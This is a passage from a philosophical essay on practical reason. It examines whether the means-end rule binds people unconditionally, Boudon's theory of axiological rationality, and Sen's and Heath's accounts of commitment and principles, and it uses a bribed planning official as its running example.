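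1. A person is irrational if she intends an end, believes that a certain means is necessary for it, and refuses to intend the means.
2. She is irrational whether or not she wants to be instrumentally rational.
3. If a requirement of reason applies to people whatever they want, it binds them unconditionally.
4. So at least one requirement of reason binds people unconditionally.

If this is right, an instrumentalist cannot dismiss the official's principle merely because it is supposed to bind her regardless of what she wants, since he already accepts one requirement of that sort.

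### Whether anyone can refuse the means to her own end

Refusing a means isn't always irrational, so the wording of the first premise matters. Someone who intends to go to Alaska may refuse to fly because she plans to go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth and knows it will hurt need not intend the pain, since it will come anyway. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to submit paperwork due in five years. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, offers a formula that allows for these cases. If you intend an end, believe that it will come about only if something else does, and believe that this other thing will happen only if you now intend it, then rationality requires you to intend this other thing. The developer violates this requirement.

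Hume would have to say that the developer is not irrational, because none of his beliefs is false. An example from Broome makes this hard to accept. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows the window is the only way out, but sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him.

One might reply that the man never really intended to live. Stephen Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, argues that a genuine norm must be one that we can reasonably expect people to follow and that they can also violate, and that no reading of the means-end rule meets both conditions. Raz allows that this is nearly right for very simple ends. If Raz doesn't reach for the glass on his desk, he probably doesn't intend to drink from it now. But larger ends involve many attitudes and habits over a long time. The developer may turn down other projects for this building, worry about it at night and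 blame himself over the drawings. Then it is more natural to say that he is failing to pursue his end than that he has dropped it.

Raz agrees that such people are irrational. He imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows she can't buy it without making an offer, and never intends to make one. But he denies that she has a reason to make the offer just because buying the car is her end. Otherwise a would-be murderer could give himself a reason to buy poison by deciding to kill somebody. Raz thinks the woman is irrational because her capacity to respond to what she takes to be reasons isn't working properly, somewhat as eyesight can fail.

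Raz adds that the same capacity can fail when no means are involved. One teacher believes she ought to care how well she teaches, but doesn't care. Another does care and believes detailed comments on essays are essential, but never writes any. Both may be weak-willed, and Raz thinks both fall short of the same standard. He concludes that there is no distinctive instrumental rationality, only a general ability to recognise and respond to reasons, which people exercise on both ends and means.

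This conclusion threatens Korsgaard's premise, because she treats the means-end rule as a principle in its own right. It is a bigger problem for instrumentalists, who want to keep a standard for means but have none for ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions other kinds of incoherence that are not specifically about means, such as refusing to intend what you believe you ought to do. If the official believed that she ought to refuse the bribe but took it, she would be incoherent in this way even if she had never made honesty one of her ends.

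### Dreier's single exception

The developer said he did not care about being instrumentally rational. The philosopher James Dreier, whose sympathies are with Hume, agrees with Korsgaard that this is no excuse. He argues from a story Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which a Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise still won't draw the conclusion. Adding premises does not help, because he doesn't draw conclusions from premises.

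The developer has the same trouble with ends and means. Suppose his friend persuades him to adopt the further end of being instrumentally rational. He now has two ends and takes the means to neither. So the means-end rule can't get its authority from a desire to follow it.

Dreier therefore accepts that this one rule binds unconditionally, but he makes it the only exception. Nobody can give reasons to a person who never connects means with ends, so following the rule is a condition of having reasons at all. He thinks all other reasons come from what people want. This is probably the best position open to an instrumentalist, because it explains why there should be only one exception. Honesty, for example, is not a condition of having reasons, as the developer shows.

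But it may not follow that all other reasons come from desires. Even if people need a certain ability in order to respond to reasons, that does not settle which reasons they have. Carroll's Tortoise, who refuses to apply modus ponens, suggests that argument cannot persuade people who never draw conclusions, but nobody infers from this that evidence can support a belief only through modus ponens. Dreier explains why the means-end rule is special, but he would need another argument to show that it is the only rule that binds people whatever they want.

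### What it means for a requirement to bind

According to the third premise, a requirement that applies to people whatever they want also binds them. Philippa Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette and club rules also apply to people whatever they want, yet a person may have no reason to obey them. Broome makes a similar point about other sources of requirements, such as convention. Convention requires you to offer your right hand to shake hands. If you offer your left, you have made a mistake by the standard of convention, but it is a separate question whether you have any reason to meet that standard.

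Broome thinks it is an open question whether people have a reason to do whatever rationality requires of them. In 2005 he had no convincing argument either way, and in *Is rationality normative?* (2007) he still found no satisfactory argument that they do.

The argument's conclusion is therefore ambiguous. It may mean only that one requirement of reason applies to everybody, whatever they want, and the developer's case supports that well. Or it may mean that everybody has a reason to comply with that requirement, whatever they want. Hampton needs this stronger claim, because instrumentalists never denied that moral rules apply to people who don't care about them, only that such people have a reason to obey. But instrumentalists need the stronger claim too, if they think the developer has a reason to file his drawings simply because he wants his building.

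Broome also has a distinctive account of what the rule requires. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* illustrates the difficulty he set out to solve. If you want to poison your wealthy aunt, you ought to use cyanide. You do want to poison her, so it seems to follow that you ought to give her cyanide, which is absurd. Broome's solution is to apply the requirement to the whole combination, so that you ought (if you intend the end, to intend the means). You can then comply by giving up the end. The developer can file his drawings or abandon the building, and either would satisfy the rule equally well.

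Raz objected that this doesn't remove the absurdity. If you have a reason to do one of two things, he argued, you have a reason to do each, and so a reason to use the cyanide. Broome's answer seems decisive. You have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could avoid it by eating lunch or by dying first, but you have no reason at all to die. A second objection, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, is that the developer could also comply by talking himself out of his well-supported belief that the drawings are necessary, which hardly looks like a way of becoming more rational. Broome could reply that this would violate a separate requirement on beliefs.

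The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that people have any reason to be coherent as such. He suggests that incoherent people always have some other fault, in an end, a belief or a missing intention. On his view, a madman who intends to start a world war but refuses to intend to launch the missile has gone wrong only because he should never have intended the war. But some incoherent people seem to have no such fault. Imagine a shopper who faces two equally good cans of beans and decides on the left one, but won't reach for it. His end is harmless, and he was equally free to take the right-hand can, so it's hard to find an attitude that he ought to change for reasons other than coherence.

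Kolodny also explains why coherence seems to matter even if it gives us no reasons. When we tell someone that she is being irrational, we remind her of what she already thinks she has reason to do. This explanation fits many cases, perhaps including the developer's, but not that of a woman who knows she should give up her plan to kill her boss and instead decides to poison the office coffee, the only means she believes will work. She goes against her own judgement, yet in one respect she becomes more coherent.

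Some philosophers have proposed reasons to be coherent, not all of which an instrumentalist can accept. Jonathan Way points to the mental effort that people waste on ends they won't pursue, a reason that suits an instrumentalist. Michael Bratman argues that people who fail to take the means to their ends fail to govern themselves, and that governing oneself is worthwhile for its own sake. Raz, who denies that we have a reason to be coherent on every occasion, thinks that the ability to act effectively is part of what makes persons valuable. Bratman and Raz defend the standard of taking the means to one's ends by appealing to something valuable apart from its results.

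### Korsgaard's further step

Korsgaard makes a stronger claim than the one in the numbered argument. She holds that people can't be required to take the means to their ends unless there are also ends they are required to have.

The would-be murderer shows why someone might think that reasons for means come from reasons for ends. If he has no reason to kill anyone, he seems to have no reason to buy the poison. Merely wanting something would then not give anyone a reason. Raz gives the converse example of Annabel, who cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old. He thinks she has a reason to feed the child, and therefore a reason to buy food, whatever her ends are.

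An instrumentalist can resist both examples. He can say that the murderer does have a reason to buy poison, but one so heavily outweighed that people find it odd to mention. He can also say that Annabel is a terrible mother without admitting that she has a reason to change. Raz openly assumes from the start that some reasons are not instrumental, so his example of Annabel is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts it. Even someone who agrees with Raz need not accept Korsgaard's conclusion, because there can be reasons to take the means as long as some ends are worth pursuing, even if none is compulsory.

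Korsgaard thinks that willing an end, unlike merely wanting it, means committing yourself to bringing it about, so a person who refuses the means breaks her own law. R. Jay Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, describes this as a normative interpretation of the choices that rational agents make. But people sometimes pursue ends they see nothing good in, for example out of spite, and they can do so competently or incompetently. It's hard to see what law of their own the incompetent ones break. Korsgaard also argues that someone who always let fear or laziness derail her would have no will of her own, and so would not exist as an agent. That may be true of a person who never follows through, but it may not apply to the developer, who has missed only one deadline.

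### Reasons to believe

Defenders of the instrumental view sometimes answer that the means-end rule is no more mysterious than the rules of sound inference. The comparison is fair, but it may not help them, because the rules of inference also seem to hold regardless of what people want.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine described the study of how we ought to form beliefs as "the technology of truth-seeking", which makes its rules advice for people who want the truth. Philosophers call this position epistemic instrumentalism. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper write in *Instrumental reasons for belief* that its supporters think you have a reason to believe something to the extent that believing it serves certain goals, such as having true beliefs and avoiding false ones.

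*Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reports two grounds on which Thomas Kelly argued against this in 2003. One is that we ordinarily talk as if reasons to believe did not depend on anyone's goals. If we tell someone that there is good evidence for something and she says she isn't interested, we don't take the remark back. This argument is weak by itself, since people also state rules of etiquette as if they applied whatever anyone's goals were.

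His other argument is that people can have reasons to believe things even when believing them would serve none of their goals. In one example, a person plans to see a film and doesn't want to know how it ends, but somebody tells her. She now has a strong reason to believe it ends that way, although believing it spoils her evening. An instrumentalist can't easily reply that everybody wants to have true beliefs, because she wants to avoid having one about the ending.

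Some instrumentalists answer that reasons to believe come from the aims of the groups people belong to, which need members with accurate beliefs. That would explain the film example, but it requires them to accept that a person's reasons may be independent of what she herself wants. Others could use Foot's distinction and say that evidence supports a claim regardless of what you want, but doesn't always give you a reason to believe it. They would then have to say that someone who dismisses overwhelming evidence on a subject that bores her has not overlooked any reason. Hume would not have gone so far, since he thought beliefs, at least, could be reasonable or unreasonable.

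Kelly's argument makes it harder to treat the means-end rule as a lone exception. But the argument concerns beliefs about facts, where everyone agrees that evidence exists. Hume denied that anything plays the part of evidence for values, while Boudon held that something does, by analogy with beliefs about facts.

Instrumentalists therefore need a fuller defence than Russell or Simon gave. If they agree with Dreier that the means-end rule is special, they have to explain why the rules of evidence are special too, and why no other requirements are. Alternatively, they can say that no requirement gives people reasons regardless of what they want. In that case, the developer who refuses to file his drawings has no reason to file them, unless wanting something is enough to create a reason, which Raz and Broome deny.

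None of this shows that the official is right to refuse the money. She meets the means-end requirement, but so does an official who rejects every applicant of a religion he despises, and so does a madman who wants a nuclear war and presses the button he knows will start it. Someone could accept all of Korsgaard's and Hampton's argument and still think that the official should take the fifty million. To answer that person, she would need a reason for never selling a decision.

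## Boudon's theory of axiological rationality

Boudon thought that ordinary people do have reasons for principles like the official's. He wanted to explain why people condemn acts like theft and corruption, and he held that they usually do so for reasons they find convincing.

### The four propositions

Boudon (1999), in *La « rationalité axiologique »*, summed up his theory in four propositions:

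1. People come to hold normative beliefs by processes analogous to those by which they come to hold descriptive beliefs.
2. A person believes that something is true if she has strong reasons to believe it.
3. In the same way, she believes that something is good or just if she has strong reasons to judge it so.
4. She must see these reasons as objectively valid.

The official might hold the descriptive belief that the developer's building is too tall and the normative belief that planners should not take money from applicants. In Boudon's view, the official can hold both beliefs for reasons, and a sociologist can explain both by finding those reasons.

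The requirement that she see her reasons as objectively valid separates judgements from tastes. In "Dissecting the 'Good Reasons' and Their Link to Rationality", a chapter of *Boudon Reexamined* (2025), edited by Gianluca Manzo, Demeulenaere quotes the philosopher James Rachels on the difference. Someone who says he likes coffee needs no reason, but someone who says an act is morally wrong does, and other people must acknowledge that reason if it is sound.

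Boudon presented his theory as a development of Weber's value rationality, though he thought it unimportant whether Weber had held it. In *Homo Sociologicus*, Boudon (2006) conceded that his interpretation does not appear in Weber's work. He defined cognitive rationality there as finding the good explanation of a phenomenon, and treated axiological rationality as the special case of finding a set of strong, connected reasons that lead to a normative conclusion.

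Weber used the term "axiological rationality" to classify actions, whereas Boudon used it mainly to explain beliefs. In Boudon's sense, a person could be axiologically rational in concluding that it is wrong to sell decisions and still sell one.

### What makes a reason strong

For Boudon, a reason's strength depends on how it compares with the alternatives, not on how strongly anyone feels about it. In *"Analytical sociology" and the explanation of beliefs*, Boudon (2012) describes a "cognitive equilibrium principle", by which a person accepts a belief once it seems to her to rest on acceptable reasons and she sees no other set of reasons that would lead to a different belief. She must also have the impression that other people would probably share her reasons, which he therefore called "transsubjective". An official who refused bribes only because her father had disliked developers would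 have a motive but not a strong reason, since she could hardly expect anyone else to accept it.

People need not have spelled out their reasons. Boudon thought they usually concentrate on what they are doing, but could recover their reasons more or less easily if they tried. The official may at first say that taking money just isn't done, and explain why only when a new colleague keeps asking.

Strong reasons also depend on what people know. In an example Boudon took from Weber, modern Westerners find it strange that people in some traditional societies perform rituals to bring rain, but not that they rub sticks together to make fire. Westerners distinguish the two because they know something about how energy changes form. People who have never learned any physics have no reason to do so. They also perform the rituals in the season when rain is likely, so rain tends to follow. They therefore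 have strong reasons, in Boudon's sense, for their false belief that the rituals bring rain.

Boudon contrasts his theory with rational choice theory, which he describes as assuming that people's reasons are basically self-interested and concern the results of their actions. In his own theory, people may also have impersonal reasons. He gives the example of a law-abiding man who will never have to face a criminal court and is nevertheless passionately against the death penalty. A self-interested agent in his position would have no reason to care, but this man does because executions contradict his ideas about how a society should punish people. Boudon explains such cases using Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who judges matters in which he has no stake.

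Consequences may still be among a person's strong reasons. Demeulenaere points out, in discussing Boudon, that people who support the death penalty because they think it works may stop supporting it when they find out that it doesn't. Boudon claims that reasons are not always about consequences, and that reasons of principle sometimes take priority. He wrote that better medicine lowered infant mortality in poor countries, which made their populations grow and helped to keep them poor. Yet nobody would seriously discuss withholding the medicine, and he concludes that respect for human life comes before the bad consequences. This is a poor example, because the deaths of children are themselves a consequence, and a worse one than slow economic growth. Boudon also says that consequences take priority over principle in other cases, but he gives no rule for telling the cases apart.

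### Clubs and the rival theories

Boudon defended his theory mainly by arguing that its rivals fail. Some social scientists attribute moral beliefs to culture. Boudon objected that this reduces every norm to a custom, whereas nobody regards political corruption as bad manners. Others, such as the philosopher Michael Ruse, attribute moral beliefs to natural selection. Boudon asked how this could explain why people find television presenters' salaries excessive but not those of sports stars, who sometimes earn far more. He had more respect for theories that explain moral beliefs by people's reasons, but these theories include only reasons about consequences.

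One of these is functionalism, according to which people approve of whatever helps a group they value to work well. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that children disapprove of cheating at marbles because they like the game and cheating spoils it. Functionalists can similarly explain why people accept that a club may choose its members, since a club full of bored or incompetent people would not function. They can even explain why a club would be unwise to stop members from leaving, since it would be keeping people who had lost interest.

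But when a sect prevents its members from leaving, outsiders don't just find it unwise. They are shocked, and they are certainly not worried about how smoothly the sect runs. Boudon is right that functionalism cannot account for this.

The consequences for members can easily explain why people object to a sect that won't let someone leave but not to a club that won't let someone join. Someone a club turns away still has the life she had before, while someone a sect won't release has lost hers. Boudon does not spell out the strong reasons he thinks people have here. Perhaps they think a group has authority over its members only as long as they consent to it. To tell the two explanations apart, one could ask people about a kindly sect that locks its gates although nobody inside has ever wanted to leave. Anyone who still objected to the lock would have a reason other than harm.

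### Theft

The writer Bernard Mandeville noticed in the eighteenth century that theft harms its victims but provides work for locksmiths and lawyers. Boudon added that it also benefits insurers, lets poor people buy stolen electronics cheaply, and raises demand for goods. Almost everybody is certain that theft is wrong, but he concluded that a person who looked only at its consequences would find them mixed and could never become certain.

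Mandeville's calculation is doubtful. A shopkeeper who buys locks would otherwise have spent the money on something else, so the locksmith's gain is somebody else's loss. People who could not count on keeping what they own would also have less reason to make or save anything. A consequentialist who considers theft as a general practice, rather than only adding up the effects of one burglary, can argue against it fairly easily.

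Boudon mostly argues against a narrower explanation, which he attributes to economists, that people approve of punishing thieves because they fear them and want to protect themselves. He objects that a witness to a theft that doesn't affect her feels indignant, not afraid, and that her indignation depends less on how much the victim lost than on whether the victim could resist. He adds that even if theft became so rare that nobody feared it, people would still think it wrong.

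These objections seem strong enough to defeat the explanation from fear. They are weaker against the idea that people condemn theft because it harms others. People who have never seen a case of smallpox still think it is bad, and people in the nearly theft-free society could think the same of theft.

Boudon's own explanation is that social order depends on the principle that what people receive should correspond to what they contribute. A thief uses illegitimate force to reward himself at someone else's expense, and so violates the idea of exchange. Boudon admits that theft has benefits and that these are reasons of a sort. But he ranks them "lexicographically" below the principle, just as a dictionary considers the second letter only for words that share the first. No amount of a benefit such as cheap electronics could then outweigh the principle.

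This explanation also has gaps. Heirs and lottery winners receive a great deal without contributing, yet people don't call them thieves. The thief differs in using illegitimate means, but calling them illegitimate already assumes that theft is wrong. The principle also doesn't explain why people are angrier when the victim is weak, since the thief's gains are equally undeserved whether the victim is weak or strong. And if people condemn theft because it threatens the social order, they are still thinking about a consequence, though not one for themselves.

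Boudon's example of the queue-jumper looks more promising, because it involves a measurable pattern. He says that people get more annoyed with a queue-jumper the longer the queue is, although the extra inconvenience to each of them tends to shrink. If they minded only the inconvenience, they should be calmer in long queues, whereas if they mind the unjustified advantage, they should be angrier, because the queue-jumper has skipped more people. But people in long queues have usually waited longer and may already be in a worse mood, and Boudon reports no measurements.

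### Miners' pay

Boudon found what he considered an excellent example of axiological rationality in Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations*. According to Boudon, Smith's contemporaries thought that miners should be paid well, while they accepted that soldiers earned little. He reconstructs their reasoning as follows:

1. Mining and soldiering take equally little training and expose people to a similar risk of death.
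2. Equal contributions deserve equal rewards.
3. People see a miner's death as an accident, but a soldier's as a sacrifice for his country, so soldiers receive glory and miners do not.
4. Miners should therefore get more money, to make up for the glory they miss.

Smith's contemporaries reasoned similarly about the public executioner. He needed little skill and had little to do, but his work was so disgusting that they thought he should earn a fairly high wage.

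The rival explanation is that employers have to pay more for dirty and dangerous work that brings no glory, because otherwise too few people would do it. Economists usually take this to be the point of Smith's chapter. It probably explains what miners actually earned better than Boudon's theory does. But it is worse at explaining why people who had nothing to do with mining thought the wages fair, unless they thought that whatever employers pay is fair. People plainly don't always think so. Boudon mentions their anger when a manager who has ruined his firm leaves with a large payoff. So his theory better explains judgements of fairness, which is what he was asking about.

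It is less clear that the reasons are strong by Boudon's own standard, which requires that people see no equally good reasons for a different conclusion. One could argue that a soldier who sacrifices himself contributes more than a miner who has an accident, and so deserves higher pay as well as glory. If Smith's contemporaries didn't find this convincing, it may be because they shared ideas about military honour.

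Boudon also applies the principle of equal rewards to an office that the sociologist C. Wright Mills described in *White Collar*. Rows of women do the same work at identical desks, and they quarrel bitterly about who sits nearer the light. Train passengers want the window seat too, but one who misses it is merely disappointed. Boudon argues that the office workers all contribute the same, so each sees any difference in treatment as an injustice, while the passengers are together only by chance. The comparison is not quite fair, since the workers sit there every day and good light is worth more to them, but this doesn't explain why they also find it intolerable when a supervisor shows the slightest preference for one of them.

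### Corruption

Boudon argues that corruption costs each taxpayer only a modest amount, which they never see. Even so, people regard corruption as serious, and governments fall easily if they seem to have fought it half-heartedly. He finds fear for oneself an even less plausible explanation here than in the case of theft. Instead, he thinks citizens hold, more or less consciously, a theory of good government on which those who govern should serve the governed and not themselves. Corruption contradicts this theory, and would do so even in a society that had permanently eliminated corruption.

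Boudon again refutes the view that people are protecting their own financial interests. But citizens may believe, rightly or wrongly, that bribery leads to unsafe buildings and bad schools for everybody, and he gives no evidence about what they believe. His principle isn't clearly independent of consequences either, because officials who serve the governed presumably do them some good.

The official's situation separates principle from consequences better than Boudon's examples do, because her colleague will sign the papers anyway and her refusal protects no one. Someone who thinks only of consequences can easily explain why the town needs a rule against bribery, but would find it harder to explain why she should follow it here. Boudon can explain this, because if she took the money she would be using her office to serve herself, whatever her colleague does.

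This gives her a reason to refuse, but not yet a reason to refuse however large the bribe. Boudon argued that principle ranks above benefits in the case of theft because theft strikes at the heart of the social system. One bribe does not bring down a system of government. Someone could agree that officials should serve the public and still think that this official ought to take the fifty million and give it to the town's hospital. Boudon's cases make it plausible that people have reasons of principle that do not reduce to their own interests, but they do not show that those reasons are unconditional.

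### From having reasons to being rational

Boudon used the word "rational" broadly. In 2006 he wrote that being rational means acting or believing "on the basis of a set of reasons perceived as strong". He accepted that people who perform rain rituals are rational by this standard. When a ritual fails, they suppose someone performed it incorrectly, much as scientists keep a useful theory and look for the mistake elsewhere.

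This seems to be the right explanation of why they believe in the rituals, but the rituals still don't bring rain. If normative beliefs are as similar to factual ones as Boudon says, people may also have strong reasons for a normative belief that is mistaken. We can therefore understand the official's refusal by finding her strong reasons, without yet knowing whether she is right.

Demeulenaere's chapter makes a similar distinction between two ambitions a social scientist may have in speaking of reasons. The minor one is to identify the motives from which people act. In this sense the Nazis' antisemitism was a reason for what they did, because their actions followed consistently from it. The major one is to show that the motives themselves make sense to anyone, whatever their culture. Demeulenaere's example is that fire services never close for the holidays. They exist to put out fires, which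 can start on any day, and nobody disputes that this is useful.

Demeulenaere thinks that Boudon had the major ambition but that many of his examples achieve only the minor one. He cites Boudon's account, which follows Weber's, of why Mithraism attracted Roman officials and soldiers. They believed in a central authority governed by impersonal rules, and in a hierarchy that people climbed by proving their competence. Mithraism, with its graded initiations, seemed to them to express the same principles. Demeulenaere agrees that the norms of the Roman state make their choice intelligible, but nothing in the account suggests that Mithraism was a good solution to the problem of choosing a religion. The same might be true of the miners and soldiers.

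Another worry is that an investigator can find reasons of the minor kind for anything after the event. Karl-Dieter Opp titled his 2014 critique of Boudon in the journal *Papers* "The Explanation of Everything", and Manzo complains that Boudon never designed research to show that reasons are what actually drives people.

To fulfil the major ambition, Boudon needs values to be correct or incorrect. Weber did speak of correctness (*Richtigkeit*), and some answers to a calculation are clearly better than others. But the only clear requirement that Demeulenaere finds in Weber's value rationality is consistency, which is close to the decisionist reading. In *The Idea of Rationality in Raymond Boudon's Theory* (2025), a chapter in a volume edited by Christian Robitaille and Robert Leroux, Demeulenaere argues that Boudon went significantly beyond Weber by extending correctness to values, and that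 this move partly opposes Weber's legacy as commonly understood. This is no objection to the move, but it means that Boudon has to explain what makes a value correct without relying on Weber.

His best attempt concerns slavery. Following the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville, Boudon says that the greatest minds of Greece and Rome accepted slavery because they thought no economy could do without it. Once other forms of organisation had proved this false, he says, people turned against slavery for good. Here a factual discovery does work rather like evidence against a value, but only for people who already thought slavery a necessary evil. A slave owner who believed that some people are born to serve would have no reason to change his mind on learning that free workers produce just as much.

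Boudon would say that slavery violates human dignity, a value he treated as too obvious to need justifying. Demeulenaere replies that if everybody recognises human dignity, it is hard to understand why so many societies had norms that violated it. He also doubts that better norms always win in the long run, as Boudon hoped, or that disputes about values always have a single solution.

Hume's point that our reasons for our ends soon run out therefore applies to Boudon too. Boudon partly answers it by noting that scientific theories also contain statements that no observation establishes, and nobody calls scientists irrational for accepting them. This is fair, but scientists can test a theory as a whole by its predictions, and Boudon doesn't describe a comparable test for a theory of good government.

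Demeulenaere also questions whether there is a separate axiological kind of rationality. He considers social dilemmas, where each person does better by breaking a rule, although everybody would be worse off if they all broke it. Bribery in a planning office could be an example. Each official gains by taking money, but if all of them do, the town they live in decays. We can call those who keep the rule moral and those who don't selfish, but in his view both are rational in the same sense, because each acts consistently with an end. The rule is a means to something that all of them want.

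This is convincing for rules that groups adopt for their mutual benefit, but Boudon meant his theory to cover more than these. Outsiders who object to a sect's locked gates are not trying to solve a dilemma of their own. Demeulenaere's earlier article on rationality contains an idea that also helps Boudon, which is that nobody can get another person to accept a norm just by saying "it is in my interest". He must show that it is in her interest too, or give her a more general reason. Demeulenaere thinks this requirement comes from what it is to justify a norm and doesn't vary between cultures. The developer cannot justify the sale of planning decisions by pointing to his profits, whereas the official can easily give her neighbours a reason for her rule. But a town could probably also justify letting applicants pay a public fee for a faster decision, so the requirement rules out some norms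 but still leaves more than one.

Even if the official's principle is correct, Boudon still has to explain why she acts on it. The impartial spectator helps to explain why people in the town would condemn the bribe, since they have nothing to gain from it, but the official has fifty million to gain. She could accept every step of Boudon's argument about good government and still want the money more. As Demeulenaere points out, Boudon gives examples in which people put their values before their interests, but he has no general account of why they do so.

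## Acting on a commitment against one's own preferences

Sen thought that people often put their values before their interests, and that economists had no way to describe this. In *Rational Fools* he criticized the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's claim that "every agent is actuated only by self interest". As the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains, Sen replied that people's choices may be a compromise among many considerations, of which their own welfare may be only one.

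### Sympathy and commitment

Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace Sen's criticism to a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A person feels sympathy when her concern for others directly affects her own welfare. She acts on a commitment when she follows a principle even though she does not expect to be better off. In Sen's example, someone who feels sick on hearing that a government tortures its prisoners has sympathy. Someone who feels no worse, but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, has a commitment.

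Sen called acting from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, which follows from his definition of sympathy. Suppose the official's brother is ill, and she gives up a holiday to pay for his treatment because his suffering makes her miserable. Losing the holiday bothers her less than watching him suffer would, so paying leaves her better off. An economist who saw her pay could correctly infer this, just as he could infer that she was better off with a coat she had bought.

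The official who refuses the bribe expects to be worse off without the fifty million, and she isn't refusing it to spare herself distress. An observer would therefore be wrong to infer from her choice that she expects to be better off. Sen called such choices "counterpreferential". They matter to economics because many economists judge how well off people are by what they choose.

In 1985 Sen separated three assumptions that economists often make together:

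- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes.
- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is her own welfare.
- Self-goal choice: she always chooses what best serves her own goals.

Sympathy conflicts only with the assumption that a person's welfare is self-centred. The official's welfare depends partly on her brother's, but she could still aim only at her own welfare. Commitment conflicts with at least one of the other two assumptions, that people aim only at their own welfare and that they pursue only their own goals. A campaigner who wants the prisoners freed, whatever the consequences for her, has a goal besides her own welfare, but she still pursues her own goals. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, also made the more controversial claim that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those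 goals include concern for others.

Acting on a commitment does not always require a sacrifice. If the developer offered the official a ten-pound bribe while a policeman stood in the doorway, refusing would serve her interests. Sen allowed for this by asking what a person would do if her interests favoured the opposite choice. If the official would still refuse, she is acting on a commitment. Mark Peacock, who has written a book about Sen's concept, likewise distinguishes sympathy from commitment by a person's reason for acting, not by whether she expects to gain.

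Sen illustrated the distinction with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second immediately takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple the first would have taken, and the first says the small one, of course. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he has the small one.

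If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he should be content, because the other boy has the large one either way. Sen inferred from the first boy's anger that he would probably have been acting on a commitment. Peacock reports that the economist Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the story shows this, and the boy may simply have been looking forward to appearing generous. But he may also be following a norm that whoever chooses should leave the larger apple. He would then be angry because the other boy gained by ignoring a rule he would have kept.

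On this reading the boy must be objecting to what the other boy did, since each would have ended up with the same apple had he made the choice himself. Peacock connects commitment with agent-relative reasons, which concern a person's own part in what happens. The official's reason for not selling her own decisions is of this kind.

### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, uses the example of a dinner guest to question how economists test for rationality. The guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. He would like the apple, but he thinks it would be rude to take the last one, so he takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, he would have taken one.

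Call taking nothing x, taking the first apple y and taking the second apple z. Write C for what the guest chooses from the options in the brackets:

C({x, y}) = {x}

C({x, y, z}) = {y}

These choices violate a condition that economists call contraction consistency, or condition α. If a person chooses an option from a set, she should also choose it from any subset that contains it. In symbols, if y is in S, S is a subset of T, and y is in C(T), then y is in C(S). Similarly, the tallest woman in a country must be the tallest on her street. The guest chooses y from the three options, but not from x and y alone.

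Anyone who always picks the highest option in a fixed ranking satisfies the condition, because adding a second apple does not change how the first compares with taking nothing. But the guest takes nothing when the basket holds one apple and takes that apple when the basket holds two. No fixed ranking of the three options produces both choices.

It would be strange to call the guest irrational for this. Sen explains that two statements can contradict each other whatever the speaker's purposes, but choices are not statements. To find an inconsistency in the guest's choices, we need to know what he was trying to do. He wanted an apple unless it was the last one, and both choices fit that aim.

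A second guest might make the same choices but care nothing for manners. He only wants an apple, and when there is only one, he leaves it out of absent-mindedness. His choices serve his aim badly and the polite guest's serve his well, but an observer who had only a record of their choices could not tell which guest was which. Sen concluded that nobody can determine whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. He made a similar case in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, where he concluded that the idea is bizarre.

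Violations can have different sources. In a stock example from decision theory, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frogs' legs. The frogs' legs suggest to him that the kitchen is good, so he has learned something about the steak. The second apple matters to the polite guest because he can now take one and still leave one for the others, not because he has learned anything about the first apple.

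A critic may reply that the guest is consistent because "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options. But the critic has to know what the guest cares about to tell that this difference matters and that, for example, which side of the basket the apple is on does not.

The last-apple example is therefore good evidence against a purely internal test of consistency, but weaker evidence for commitment. A guest who left the apple only because his hostess was glaring at him would also violate condition α, but out of self-interest. The official satisfies the condition when she refuses the developer, because adding or removing sums of money never changes her choice. She might violate it in smaller matters, such as taking a calendar from a pile the developer leaves for the whole office but refusing one when it is the only one he brings.

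### Heath's principles

The boy with the small apple objected to an action, and the polite guest avoided one. The usual theory of choice leaves out such attitudes toward actions. Its agents have beliefs about the state of the world and desires for outcomes, but they care about an action only for what it may lead to. In *Following the Rules* (2008), the philosopher Joseph Heath adds principles as a third attitude, which he defines as preferences among actions.

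Tippit (2014), in *Modeling exogenous moral norms*, quotes Heath, who treats principles separately from preferences among outcomes because rules usually classify actions as permissible or impermissible rather than rank outcomes. Heath suspects that economists have avoided principles out of a vague fear of admitting mysterious mental states, but he finds principles no more mysterious than desires. Decision theorists take preferences among outcomes as given, and they could do the same with principles.

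He describes a decision as the pruning of a tree. An agent cuts away the options she believes are impossible, then those that social norms forbid, and picks the one she most desires from what remains. An official who decided this way would have ruled out selling the permit before she thought about what the money could buy.

Heath also offers a formula that weighs principles and outcomes together:

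v(a) = n(a) + Σ p(o|a) × u(o)

Here n(a) is how appropriate the agent considers the action a in itself, and the sum is the expected utility of its outcomes. Tippit reproduces Heath's example, in which there are three possible states of the world, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%.

| Action | n(a) | Expected utility | v(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 10 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.2 | 13.2 |
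| a₂ | 6 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 | 11 |
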